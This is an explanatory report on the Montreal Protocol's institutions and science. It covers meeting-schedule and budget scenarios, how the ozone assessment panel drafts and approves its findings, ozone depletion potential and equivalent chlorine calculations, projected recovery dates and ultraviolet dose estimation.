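| MOP | Every year | Every year, with a preparatory segment of five days that takes in the OEWG's negotiations | Every two years |
| OEWG | Every year, in person | Online briefings | In years without a MOP |
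| Panels' progress reports | Every year | Every year | Once every four years |
| Full assessments | Every four years | Every four years | Every four years |
| Budget, 2028–2031 | $24.7 million | $20.7 million | $18.3 million |

Biennial meetings would save about $6.4 million over the four years, roughly a quarter of the budget. The panels' meetings and travel would account for only $310,000 of this, about 5% before overheads. Most of the rest would come from holding fewer large conferences.

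The panels cost little to run because the experts volunteer their time and often find meeting rooms at no charge. In 2025 the refrigeration committee met at Danfoss in Denmark and at Midea in China, both of which make cooling equipment. The panels' own meetings cost 4–6% of the trust fund's total each year between 2022 and 2025.

The biennial scenario would not delay the full assessments, because the MOP would be held in odd years and the parties would still consider the 2030 reports in 2031. But a request made between assessments, like the one on HFC-23, would wait two years for the next MOP instead of one. An adjustment that the parties were ready to adopt in an even year might also wait twelve months, in addition to the usual six months before it takes effect. If the adjustment concerned a long-lived gas, most of the extra year's emissions would still be in the atmosphere decades later.

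The parties could avoid some of these delays by adding an extraordinary MOP of a day or half a day to an OEWG meeting whenever a decision could not wait. The Ozone Secretariat suggested this, but also warned of bottlenecks. The effect of less frequent work on the quality of the assessments is harder to predict. In July 2026, the Secretariat compiled a list of points that delegates wanted it to take up with TEAP, including this question.

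The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes a split over the scenarios. Australia favoured biennial meetings because a year is often too short to see the results of a decision. The parties to most other environmental treaties meet every two or three years. Grenada and Iran replied that those treaties have been less successful than the Montreal Protocol. India, supported by 14 other parties, objected that online meetings put developing countries at a disadvantage and that decisions would pile up between biennial meetings. It added that even large cuts would leave the treaty's finances at risk if only 75% of contributions continued to be paid.

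The Secretariat's forecasts mostly support India on the last point. If 75% of contributions are paid, the current pattern of meetings would take the cash balance below the required reserve in 2031. With biennial meetings, the balance would still fall every year until then but would stay above the reserve in 2031.

One delegate called unpaid contributions the "root cause" of the problem, and the figures give that view some support. The usual shortfall is 27% of a yearly budget of about $6.2 million, or $1.7 million, slightly more than the $1.6 million a year that biennial meetings would save. If every party paid in full, contributions could probably cover the current meeting schedule.

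The parties did not choose between the scenarios in November. Norway had argued in July that any change should start as a trial, and the MOP agreed to some small trials for 2027. The OEWG will meet for four days instead of five, TEAP will present its progress report online, and the Secretariat will use translation software for meeting documents. The MOP's bureau, the small group of officers who help run it, will work only in English. Separately, the parties agreed to hold some technical meetings in person less often.

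The savings are likely to be modest. An extra day of meetings in Nairobi costs about $110,000, so cutting a day might save a similar amount. That is less than half of the $245,000 increase the Ozone Secretariat had recommended for the 2027 budget. The trial keeps both annual meetings, so it will provide little evidence about the delays a biennial cycle would cause.

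## How the Scientific Assessment Panel writes its report

The SAP has a little over three years between the parties' instructions and its deadline, and it spends most of that time on drafts and reviews. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists four co-chairs for the 2026 round: Lucy Carpenter of the University of York, David Fahey of NOAA, Kenneth Jucks of NASA and Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda. Fahey and Safari also co-chaired the 2022 report.

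### Authors, drafts and reviewers

The parties set the topics, and the co-chairs work with a group of scientific advisers to turn them into chapters. Together, the co-chairs and advisers form a steering committee, which also proposes authors and reviewers. In 2024 the panel sent a discussion paper to other scientists for comment and chose the lead authors.

Governments have some say at this stage. For the previous round, the panel sent its draft outline to policymakers as well as scientists, and the co-chairs considered experts the parties suggested, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022).

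In January and February 2025 the lead authors assembled their teams. The chapter on ODSs has three lead authors and seven co-authors. The teams had rough drafts ready that April, when the lead authors met the steering committee in York. Each chapter then went through two rounds of review. In each round, the steering committee read a draft, outside reviewers commented on it, and the authors revised it. NOAA's published timetable put the outside reviews in September and October 2025 and in late April 2026.

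Every chapter has a review editor, who checks that the authors deal properly with all the reviewers' comments. In the 2022 round, more than 100 reviewers sent over 3,500 comments on the first drafts.

The 2026 timetable also required journals to have accepted every cited paper by 1 June 2026, which excludes work that has not been peer reviewed. The Meeting of the Parties will not consider the report until late 2027, about 17 months after that cut-off, so the evidence will be fairly old by the time governments use it. The panel's yearly progress reports fill part of that gap.

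### Who has the last word

The authors were due to finish the chapters by 30 June. The panel met in Geneva from 20 to 24 July to settle the Executive Summary, the part that most officials will read. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) lists the organisation as host.

The 2022 meeting was also held over a week in Geneva. According to NOAA, the steering committee brought a draft, and the 74 people present, who attended as authors, editors, reviewers or invited experts, revised it and approved it line by line. They also wrote a shorter set of highlights during the week. Governments had no vote on the text, whereas at the IPCC governments approve the summary line by line.

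The main benefit is that no government can block or weaken a finding. In December 2025, UNEP released its Global Environment Outlook, an assessment involving hundreds of scientists, without the usual summary negotiated by governments. Countries had failed to agree on one for the first time, mainly because of a dispute over fossil fuels (Taipei Times, 2025). The SAP can't lose its summary in this way. But the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the SAP's process, because the ozone treaty does not regulate fossil fuels and fewer countries have a strong reason to obstruct its science.

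There are risks too. The people who approve the summary are mostly those who wrote the report, or those whom its leaders and editors picked. If they share a blind spot, the meeting is unlikely to expose it. The 1985 assessors also spent a week with senior outside reviewers, and they still left out the chemistry behind the ozone hole. (Government delegates would probably not have noticed the omission either.)

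A second risk is that governments feel less bound by a text they did not negotiate, so a delegate can dismiss it more easily. But the parties write the questions, which makes it harder for them to call the answers irrelevant. The panel is also partly tied to governments, since two of its four co-chairs work for US agencies that help sponsor the report.

### The evidence

Ground stations provide the longest ozone records, and operators can recalibrate the instruments. The Ozone Trends Panel used recalibrated ground records to catch the faulty satellite trends in the 1980s. Satellites cover the whole globe and can measure ozone and related gases at different heights, but their instruments wear out and drift. Instruments on balloons and aircraft take measurements inside the ozone layer.

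The panel relies on air measurements at surface stations to track the gases that destroy ozone. A long-lived gas mixes through the lower atmosphere within a year or two, so scientists can calculate its global average from a modest number of stations. They can then estimate global emissions of the gas from the trend in that average and the gas's lifetime.

Chemistry-climate models calculate winds, temperature, sunlight and chemical reactions together on a three-dimensional grid, so a change in one affects the others. This matters because chlorine is no longer the only important influence on ozone. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there. The panel expects carbon dioxide and methane to raise global ozone above its 1960s level during this century, and nitrous oxide to lower it. Modellers can also simulate the same world with and without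 limits on CFCs, a comparison that measurements cannot provide.

The two most recent Antarctic ozone holes show why the panel looks at long records. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). Its ozone deficit on the worst day was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The Geneva meeting fell between that hole and the much larger one of 2026, so a panel that relied on the latest season would have reached an optimistic conclusion in July and had to reverse it by November.

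The models and the measurements sometimes disagree. In the panel's 2022 report, both showed ozone recovering in the upper stratosphere, but in the lower stratosphere at middle latitudes the models produced a small recovery that the measurements did not show. The panel listed this discrepancy among the main unsolved problems and said scientists needed to resolve it to understand the recovery fully.

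### How the panel states its confidence

The panel gives a number with an error range where it can. In 2022 it reported that chlorine in the lower atmosphere from controlled chemicals fell by 15.4 ± 4.1 parts per trillion a year between 2016 and 2020. Chlorine from short-lived gases, which mostly come from human activity and which the treaty does not control, rose by 2.1 ± 0.6 parts per trillion a year, offsetting about 14% of the decline.

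Elsewhere the panel uses words, as when it wrote that total ozone over Antarctica was continuing to recover but that it had "low confidence" in the limited evidence of recovery anywhere else since 1996. Total ozone is all the ozone above a point on the ground, and most of it is in the lower stratosphere, where the measurements showed no recovery. A clear improvement higher up can therefore leave the total almost unchanged, so the wording doesn't mean that the panel thought the treaty was failing.

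The panel also reports what it can't explain. It found unexpected emissions of several CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and HFC-23. It thought that some probably came from by-products or from leaks of feedstocks (controlled chemicals that factories use up in making other products), and described the rest as "not understood". That is more useful to a government deciding where to send inspectors than a confident range that covers only the known sources, which is what the 1985 assessors gave for ozone loss.

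### Options without recommendations

The parties want to know what further controls would achieve, so the panel estimates how much ozone would change if emissions of a gas changed by a given amount. NOAA gives these estimates from the 2022 report. A Dobson unit measures total ozone, which averages about 300 units worldwide, so one unit is roughly 0.3% of that average.

| If the world were to | Estimated effect |
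|---|---|
| end emissions from the use of ODSs as feedstock | Chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere return to their 1980 level almost 4 years sooner |
| end emissions of methyl bromide from fumigating traded goods | The same return comes 2 years sooner |
| end emissions of dichloromethane, a short-lived solvent | About 1 Dobson unit more ozone |
| cut human emissions of nitrous oxide by an average of 3% over 2023–2070 | About 0.5 Dobson units more ozone over that period |

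The rows are not directly comparable. For the first three, the panel assumed that emissions stop, so the figures show the most a ban could achieve. For nitrous oxide, it assumed only a small cut, which would still provide roughly half the benefit of eliminating dichloromethane emissions. The panel does not estimate what any of the measures would cost or whether they are practical, so a government can't conclude from the table that it should start with nitrous oxide, much of which comes from farming.

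The panel still has some influence because it chooses which options to calculate. It grouped these estimates under the heading "Future Policy Considerations", and some of its sentences come close to advice. It wrote, for example, that cutting future CFC and HCFC emissions requires dealing with leaks from old equipment and from permitted industrial uses. It also warned that several satellite instruments would retire within a few years and that, without replacements, scientists would find it harder to monitor and explain changes in the ozone layer. The warning is probably correct, but atmospheric scientists also have a professional interest in new satellites.

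The panel's remarks can also shape the next set of questions the parties ask it. In 2022 the panel listed wildfires, volcanic eruptions, rocket launches and supersonic aircraft among its growing concerns, and in 2023 the parties put all four on its list of topics.

### From the 2022 findings to the 2026 report

NOAA had put the new 55-page Executive Summary online by early November 2026. The full report had not appeared by early December and was due at the end of the year. It updates the trends in ODSs and HFCs, the state of ozone worldwide and at the poles, and the links between ozone and climate. It also covers the effects of stratospheric aerosol injection.

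These updates start from the panel's 2022 findings. The panel concluded then that the treaty was working and that Antarctica would be the last region to recover. It also estimated that the cuts in ODSs would avoid about 0.5–1°C of global warming by mid-century. That estimate is relative to a scenario the panel called extreme, in which uncontrolled ODSs grew by 3–3.5% every year.

The panel found that emissions of HFC-23 were up to eight times larger than expected. It also found that, weighted by their warming effect, combined emissions of CFCs and HCFCs were still about as large as those of the HFCs that had replaced them. Scientists had traced at least half of the unexpected CFC-11 emissions to one region, and large reductions followed, but the panel could not tell whether all of the unexpected emissions had stopped.

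Research since 2022 suggests that feedstocks are a bigger problem than the panel had estimated. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, Reimann, Western and colleagues projected that emissions linked to feedstocks would equal 3.6% of the amount produced between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changed, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.5%. The higher rate could delay the recovery of ozone at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration. The 2022 estimate of almost 4 years came from a different comparison, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the newer work strengthens the case for examining the feedstock exemption.

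### Stratospheric aerosol injection

Stratospheric aerosol injection means spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Most versions use sulphur, which forms droplets of sulphuric acid, as it does after a large volcanic eruption. The droplets provide a surface for the chlorine reaction that the 1985 assessors left out of their models. Adding droplets while the stratosphere still held a lot of chlorine would make more of that chlorine able to destroy ozone. The droplets would also absorb heat, warming the stratosphere and changing the winds that carry ozone around the globe.

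The 2022 report was the first in which the SAP gave stratospheric aerosol injection its own chapter. The panel found that injection could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay the ozone layer's recovery. The size of these effects would depend on the method of injection and the amount of warming to be offset, and the panel said that gaps in knowledge prevented a firmer evaluation.

The parties had asked only about the effect on ozone, and the panel did not judge whether anyone should try the idea. A government considering it would also need evidence about rainfall, crops and the benefits of the cooling, and would have to look for most of that elsewhere.

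Modellers have kept working on the question. *Stratospheric ozone projections under sulfur-based stratospheric aerosol injection* (Bednarz, Butler and colleagues, 2026) and *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection scenario* (Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues, 2026) each compare results from several models that ran the same injection experiment. As in 1985, comparing models under a shared scenario can reveal where they disagree, but not the errors they have in common.

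The work by Bednarz and colleagues was still a preprint in January 2026, so under the citation rule the SAP's authors could use it only if a journal accepted it by June. The same condition applied to the paper by Jörimann and colleagues, which came out on 11 August, after the Geneva meeting.

### Twenty questions for other readers

Even the Executive Summary is difficult for readers without a scientific background, so the panel also publishes *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*. Each entry gives a short answer that makes sense by itself, then a longer explanation with figures. The first question is what ozone is, and some later ones address common misunderstandings, such as the belief that ozone depletion is the main cause of climate change.

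Ross Salawitch is lead author of the 2026 update and has five co-authors. One is Fahey, a co-chair of the panel, who therefore helps to write both the popular version and the technical one. NOAA expects to release the update in early 2027, some months before delegates discuss the full assessment at the Open-ended Working Group.

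## Ozone depletion potential and equivalent chlorine as tools of regulation

The SAP reports on the whole atmosphere, but governments regulate tonnes of particular chemicals, so the parties need a way to relate the two. The ozone depletion potential (ODP) of a gas is the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11, and the parties wrote it into the treaty's limits. Equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) adds up the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. The treaty's limits do not refer to it, but the SAP uses it to estimate how much sooner the atmosphere would recover if the parties tightened a control.

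### One weight for each gas

Donald Wuebbles proposed the ozone depletion potential (ODP) in the early 1980s at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose forecasts of ozone loss kept changing. To find the ODP of a gas, a modeller simulates steady emissions of it until ozone stops changing, does the same for an equal mass of CFC-11, and divides the first ozone loss by the second. CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of 1. The ratio is much more stable than the forecasts because an error in the stratospheric chemistry usually shifts both losses in the same direction, so much of it cancels.

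In 1992 Susan Solomon of NOAA and colleagues published a shortcut, the semi-empirical ODP, which relies mostly on measurements:

ODPᵢ = (fᵢ / f₁₁) × (τᵢ / τ₁₁) × (Mᵢ⁻¹ / M₁₁⁻¹) × (n_Cl + α n_Br) / 3

The subscript i stands for the gas in question and 11 for CFC-11. The other symbols are:

- f, the fractional release, is the share of the gas that has broken down and freed its chlorine or bromine by the time the air reaches a given part of the stratosphere.
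- τ is the gas's average lifetime in the atmosphere.
- M is the molecular mass. A tonne of a lighter gas contains more molecules, which is why the formula uses the inverse.
- n_Cl and n_Br are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in each molecule.
- α, about 60, is the number of chlorine atoms that it takes to destroy as much ozone as one bromine atom.

The 3 is there because CFC-11 has three chlorine atoms.

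HCFC-22, for decades the usual refrigerant in home air conditioners, has one chlorine atom and a molecular mass of 86.5, against 137.4 for CFC-11. Hydroxyl attacks it in the lower atmosphere, so it lasts only about 11.6 years, while CFC-11 lasts about 52. In mid-latitude air that has spent three years in the stratosphere, roughly 13% of the HCFC-22 has broken down, compared with 47% of the CFC-11. The formula then gives:

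(0.13 / 0.47) × (11.6 / 52) × (137.4 / 86.5) × (1 / 3) ≈ 0.033

A tonne of HCFC-22 thus destroys about a thirtieth as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11. The treaty lists its ozone depletion potential as 0.055, which is two-thirds higher. For two other gases, the same calculation also gives values that differ from the treaty's, one higher and one lower.

| Gas | Lifetime | Fractional release | ODP from the formula | ODP in the treaty |
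|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 52 years | 0.47 | 1 | 1.0 |
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 0.23 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| HCFC-22 | 11.6 years | 0.13 | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| Halon 1301 | 72 years | 0.28 | 15 | 10.0 |

Scientific ODP values change whenever measurements improve. If the fractional release of HCFC-22 were 0.15 instead of 0.13, its ODP would be 0.038. A revision to the estimates for CFC-11 affects every other gas's ODP, because CFC-11 is the reference gas. Until 2013 the assessments put its lifetime at 45 years. The later figure of 52 years lowered ODPs by about 13% for gases whose own lifetime estimates stayed the same.

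The ODP also does not show when the damage occurs, since it counts all the ozone that a tonne will ever destroy. HCFC-22 does most of its damage within a couple of decades, whereas CFC-11 does its damage over more than a century. A rough way to count only the first ten years is to replace each lifetime τ in the formula with τ(1 − e^(−10/τ)), ignoring the time that the gas takes to reach the stratosphere. The ODP of HCFC-22 is then about 0.11, more than three times the usual figure. The difference was relevant in the early 1990s, when HCFCs were a leading substitute for CFCs and stratospheric chlorine had not yet peaked. A government that wanted to keep the peak low had more reason to worry about HCFC-22 than it would have inferred from the usual ODP.

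### Capping a weighted total

Article 3 of the Protocol, titled "Calculation of control levels" in UNEP's handbook, sets out how to calculate the quantity that the treaty caps. A government multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its ODP, as listed in the treaty's annexes, then adds up the results within each group of chemicals. The sum is the "calculated level", usually expressed in ODP tonnes.

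A country has one calculated level for production and another for consumption. Production excludes what the country destroys by an approved technology and what its factories use as feedstock. Feedstock use therefore has no limit, although countries must still report the amounts every year (Reimann and colleagues, 2026). Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, regardless of when buyers release the gas, so a country that produces 180 ODP tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has a consumption of 150.

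Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11 to blow foam and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 to clean electronics. The treaty assigns CFC-11 an ODP of 1.0 and CFC-113 an ODP of 0.8, so the calculated level is 100 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.8 = 180 ODP tonnes. If the treaty requires a 50% cut, the country must reach 90 ODP tonnes, but it can choose how to divide the cut between the two chemicals.

| Choice | CFC-11, tonnes | CFC-113, tonnes | Calculated level |
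|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Spare the electronics makers | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Spare the foam makers | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The cap therefore lets industry cut first wherever substitutes are cheapest, and negotiators do not need to know in advance where that will be. If the government lets companies trade quotas, foam makers who find a substitute early can sell their share to electronics makers who have not. A separate limit for each chemical would have forced both to cut by half at the same time, probably at a higher cost for the same benefit to the ozone layer.

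A country can offset one substance against another only within the same group. The five CFCs in the original treaty form one group and the three halons another. Under a single combined cap, giving up one tonne of halon 1301 would have allowed ten more tonnes of CFC-11. That might have been efficient, but fire protection would have competed with refrigerators and spray cans for the same allowance.

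Trading within a group protects ozone only to the extent that the weights are accurate. CFC-11 and CFC-12 both have a treaty value of 1.0, so a country that replaces 100 tonnes of CFC-12 with 100 tonnes of CFC-11 doesn't change its calculated level. By the formula, however, the ozone damage rises from 73 to 100 ODP tonnes. This error is tolerable because the values within the group are fairly close. It would be much more serious in a combined group, since the treaty undervalues halon 1301 by about a third.

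When the parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016, they based the calculated levels of these gases on global warming potential instead of ozone depletion potential, because HFCs have almost no effect on ozone. Global warming potential compares the warming from a tonne of a gas with the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

### Why the treaty keeps its old values

A footnote in the 1987 treaty described the ODPs as estimates that the parties would review and revise periodically. Article 2, paragraph 9 allows the parties to revise them by adjustment, but they have rarely done so. One exception is methyl bromide, whose ODP was 0.7 when it was added to the treaty and is now 0.6.

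Revising the treaty's ODP values would cause trouble because the limits are set in ODP tonnes. A country with an HCFC cap of 55 ODP tonnes can produce 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 at the treaty value of 0.055. If the parties changed the value to 0.033 and left the cap alone, the country could produce almost 1,700 tonnes. They could recalculate the cap as well, but that would alter the positions of countries that mostly used HCFC-22 and of those that mostly used other HCFCs, and each revision would give somebody a reason to reopen negotiations. Companies that had planned investments around the old quotas would also object.

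A simpler reason the old values have done little harm is that the parties have set most limits on ODSs to fall to zero or nearly zero, where the weighting makes little or no difference. The ODP mainly affects the reductions before then. In developed countries the HCFC limit has been close to zero since 2020, so the difference between 0.033 and 0.055 hardly matters there now. It still has some effect in Article 5 parties, which had to reduce HCFCs by 67.5% by 2025 and can choose which ones to give up first until the general phase-out in 2030.

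The result is two sets of ODPs, a legal one for judging compliance and a scientific one that the SAP updates. This arrangement seems sensible for a treaty that was heading for a phase-out, but fixed weights would be harder to defend in one designed to allow permanent trading between gases.

### Adding up the chlorine and bromine

ODPs describe what a tonne of emissions does over its lifetime, and they don't show how much chlorine and bromine the stratosphere holds in a particular year. For that the SAP uses EESC:

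EESC(t) = Σ fᵢ × (n_Cl + α n_Br) × ρᵢ(t − Γ)

Here ρᵢ is the mixing ratio of gas i near the ground, in parts per trillion, and the sum covers all the long-lived gases that carry chlorine or bromine. Γ is the age of air, the time since the air entered the stratosphere. It averages about 3 years in the lower stratosphere at mid-latitudes and about 5.5 years over the poles. Scientists use a bromine weight α of 60 at mid-latitudes and 65 at the poles. They also average ρ over a spread of ages, because a parcel of stratospheric air contains air that arrived at different times.

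The contributions of a few gases show how the weights work. The values are rounded and describe surface air in about 2020, which reached the mid-latitude lower stratosphere in about 2023.

| Gas | Mixing ratio, parts per trillion | Calculation | Contribution to EESC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 225 | 225 × 3 × 0.47 | 317 |
| CFC-12 | 500 | 500 × 2 × 0.23 | 230 |
| HCFC-22 | 250 | 250 × 1 × 0.13 | 33 |
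| Halon 1301 | 3.3 | 3.3 × 60 × 0.28 | 55 |
| Methyl bromide | 6.6 | 6.6 × 60 × 0.60 | 238 |

Methyl bromide contributes about as much to equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) as CFC-12, although CFC-12 is about 75 times more abundant in the air. Much of the methyl bromide comes from the oceans and other natural sources. HCFC-22 is more abundant than CFC-11 but contributes only a tenth as much. Stratospheric air over the poles is older and nearly all its CFC-11 has broken down, so the same surface air eventually produces a much higher EESC there.

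To judge recovery, the SAP compares EESC with its 1980 level, about 1,071 parts per trillion at mid-latitudes. Satellite records of ozone go back only to late 1978, and 1980 comes before the large losses over Antarctica became obvious. The idea is that ozone depletion should be small again if chlorine and bromine return to an amount at which it was still small.

However, changes in method can move the benchmark even when the atmosphere stays the same. In 2018 Andreas Engel of Goethe University Frankfurt and colleagues pointed out that the molecules that have already broken down tend to be those that have spent longest in the stratosphere, so the calculation should give more weight to older air. CFC levels rose quickly in the 1970s, so the older air in the stratosphere in 1980 held less chlorine than scientists had assumed. The correction lowered the 1980 benchmark and delayed the calculated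 return to it at mid-latitudes by more than ten years. NOAA now lists Engel as one of three lead authors for the chapter on ODSs in the 2026 assessment.

### From tonnes to a date

The SAP works out the effect of possible controls in its chapter for policymakers. In the 2022 report, this chapter was *Scenarios and Information for Policymakers* (Daniel, Reimann and colleagues, 2022). The chapter needs both atmospheric and industrial knowledge. Its two review editors were Wuebbles and Lambert Kuijpers, a former co-chair of TEAP.

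The authors first build a baseline, which is their best guess at future emissions under existing rules. This requires estimates of future production, of leaks from factories, and of the "banks", meaning the gas still sitting in old refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers. A simple model then turns the emissions into concentrations. For a gas with total mass B in the atmosphere, emissions E and lifetime τ, the model is:

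dB/dt = E − B/τ

Scientists convert the concentrations into equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) and find the year when it returns to the 1980 level. They then remove one source of emissions, repeat the calculation and compare the two dates.

A made-up case shows the size of the effect. Suppose factories leak 10,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, a common feedstock, every year for 40 years. With a lifetime of about 30 years, the extra amount in the air at the end is:

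10,000 × 30 × (1 − e^(−40/30)) ≈ 221,000 tonnes

One part per trillion of carbon tetrachloride in the atmosphere weighs about 27,000 tonnes, so the leak adds roughly 8 parts per trillion. Each molecule has four chlorine atoms, and about 56% of the gas has broken down in three-year-old air, so the leak raises EESC by 8 × 4 × 0.56, or about 18 parts per trillion. If EESC is falling by 7 parts per trillion a year as it nears the benchmark, the leak delays its return to that level by a little over two and a half years.

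The last step explains why modest emissions can delay the return date by several years. EESC falls more slowly over time because the gases that remain are the long-lived ones. If it were falling by only 3.5 parts per trillion a year, the same leak would delay the return by five years. A long delay can therefore result from a fairly small amount of extra chlorine and mean a similarly small loss of ozone.

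By this method, the 2022 report ranked ending feedstock emissions, which would bring recovery forward by almost four years, above ending methyl bromide fumigation of traded goods, which would bring it forward by two. According to NOAA's copy of the summary, most of the gain from feedstocks would come from carbon tetrachloride, and ending these emissions would also reduce warming. The ranking depends on the baseline, and Reimann and colleagues have since estimated that continued feedstock emissions could delay recovery by about seven years.

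The return date also ignores when the benefit arrives. Methyl bromide lasts less than a year in the air, so a ban on its use would lower EESC within a few years. A cut in carbon tetrachloride would take decades to have its full effect. To allow for this, the assessments have also compared options by adding up the excess of EESC over its 1980 level, year by year, until the excess disappears:

∫ (EESC(t) − EESC₁₉₈₀) dt

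Integrated excess chlorine and the return date can give different comparisons of the same controls. One control might lower EESC by 10 parts per trillion immediately and hold that reduction for 40 years, while another's reduction grows steadily from zero to 20 parts per trillion over the same period. Both remove 400 part-per-trillion-years of excess chlorine, but the second brings the return date forward twice as far. A government worried about skin cancer among people alive now would have a reason to prefer the first, but would choose the second if it compared only return dates.

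### Gases that equivalent chlorine leaves out

Some of the options in the 2022 report can't be measured on the EESC scale. Nitrous oxide contains no chlorine or bromine, so its EESC is zero, as is its ODP under the semi-empirical formula. It destroys ozone through nitrogen oxides. A full atmospheric model can still calculate an ODP for it, and in 2009 A. R. Ravishankara, John Daniel and Robert Portmann of NOAA found a value of 0.017. That is only half the formula's value for HCFC-22, but human activity releases about 11 million tonnes of nitrous oxide a year, or nearly 190,000 ODP tonnes. Ravishankara and his colleagues concluded that it had become the largest ozone-depleting emission. In 2026 Lesotho correctly described it as an ODS outside the treaty's controls, but was wrong to call it the last one.

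The Montreal Protocol does not control very short-lived substances, which are gases that contain chlorine or bromine and last less than about six months. Chloroform lasts 149 days and bromoform 24, according to the summary that NOAA and its partners published in 2022. Only a small part of these emissions reaches the stratosphere, and the amount depends on where and when they are released. Strong updraughts over the tropics can carry a gas to the stratosphere before it breaks down, while the same amount released in a northern winter may do much less harm. A single ozone depletion potential therefore cannot describe such a gas, and the usual calculation of equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine omits it.

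For these cases the SAP runs models and reports the change in ozone in Dobson units, as it did for dichloromethane and nitrous oxide in 2022. It added that the ozone loss from dichloromethane would reverse quickly if emissions stopped, and that the 3% cut in nitrous oxide would reduce the extra heat trapped by the atmosphere by about 0.04 watts per square metre over 2023–2100. Dobson units are a better measure of what the treaty is meant to protect, and they put the effects of chlorine, bromine and nitrogen on one scale. However, calculating these changes requires a full model of the atmosphere and depends on its assumptions about the future climate, whereas anyone with a list of concentrations can check an EESC figure.

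### When the ozone layer recovers

In the 2022 assessment the SAP expected total ozone to return to its 1980 level at these times:

| Region | Return to 1980 ozone |
|---|---|
| Average from 60°N to 60°S | around 2040 |
| Arctic | around 2045 |
| Antarctic | around 2066 |

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) repeats these dates and states that they depend on current policies remaining in place. After the much larger hole of 2026, NOAA (2026) still expected recovery later this century.

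The SAP projects that mid-latitude EESC will return to 1,071 parts per trillion only in the 2060s, about two decades after the near-global average of ozone recovers to its 1980 level. Most of the difference comes from greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide slows ozone destruction in the upper stratosphere, so ozone can reach its 1980 level while the air still contains more chlorine than it did in 1980.

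This makes the date of ozone recovery an awkward measure of the treaty's success. If governments cut carbon dioxide and methane sharply, the near-global average of ozone would probably recover later, even if every country complied with the treaty. Some earlier assessments relied mostly on a single greenhouse gas scenario, so they could not show how much the recovery dates depended on it. The average can also hide regional differences. Climate change speeds up the circulation that carries ozone out of the tropics, so ozone there could stay below its 1980 level even after the average has recovered. The SAP listed the effect of climate change on tropical ozone among its growing concerns.

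Chlorine and bromine remain the main cause of ozone depletion over Antarctica. WMO reports that the excess of ODSs in the Antarctic stratosphere, relative to levels before the ozone hole, has fallen by about a third in the 25 years since its peak around 2000. At a constant rate, ODSs would return to their earlier level around 2075, but the decline is likely to slow.

The decline in ODS levels already makes the ozone hole smaller in bad years. Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole, which reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ODS levels had been the same as in 2000.

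The 1980 benchmark is a convention, which the SAP has kept partly so that readers can compare each report with previous ones. The SAP has acknowledged that ozone may have started to fall earlier in some regions, so it has sometimes also given dates for a return to 1960 levels. Before industry, methyl chloride and methyl bromide from natural sources would have produced an EESC of roughly 400 parts per trillion at mid-latitudes, so well over half of the 1980 level was man-made. If the benchmark were close to the natural level, recovery would come after 2100. Even if all emissions had stopped in 2020, the CFC-12 left in the air at the end of the century would still add about 105 parts per trillion to EESC.

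## How the environmental panel assesses harm from ultraviolet radiation

The EEAP estimates in several steps how much harm, such as skin cancer, a given level of chlorine will cause. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet-B (UV-B), the band from 280 to 315 nanometres, reach the ground. Biologists convert the extra radiation into a dose, weighting each wavelength by the damage it does, and then estimate how much disease or ecological loss the dose causes. The physics in the early steps is well established, but the later steps are much better understood for some kinds of harm than for others.

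### From ozone to dose

Ozone absorbs light strongly at 300 nanometres, much less at 320 and hardly at all beyond 340. A loss of ozone therefore mostly adds the shortest wavelengths, which are scarce at the ground but do the most harm per unit of energy. To measure that harm, researchers expose skin, cells or plants to one narrow band at a time and record how much energy it takes to produce the same effect. They use the results to draw up an action spectrum, which gives each wavelength a weight according to its effect per unit of energy. In the standard one for sunburn, light at 298 nanometres has a weight of 1, light at 310 about 0.07, and light at 340 only 0.001.

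The biologically weighted dose rate is the sunlight at each wavelength, E(λ), multiplied by the action spectrum, A(λ), and added up:

E_bio = ∫ E(λ) A(λ) dλ

The UV index in weather forecasts is this sum for sunburn, in watts per square metre, times 40.

For a quick estimate of how the dose responds to ozone, scientists use a power rule:

E₂ / E₁ = (O₁ / O₂)^RAF

When total ozone changes from O₁ to O₂, the dose of harmful ultraviolet radiation is multiplied by (O₁/O₂)^RAF, where RAF is the radiation amplification factor, about 1.2 for sunburn. If ozone falls by 10%, from 300 to 270 Dobson units, sunburning radiation is multiplied by (300/270)^1.2, a rise of about 13%. For small losses, the RAF is approximately the percentage rise in dose for each 1% of ozone lost. This approximation fails for large losses. Halving the ozone would multiply the dose by 2.3, but the approximation gives 1.6.

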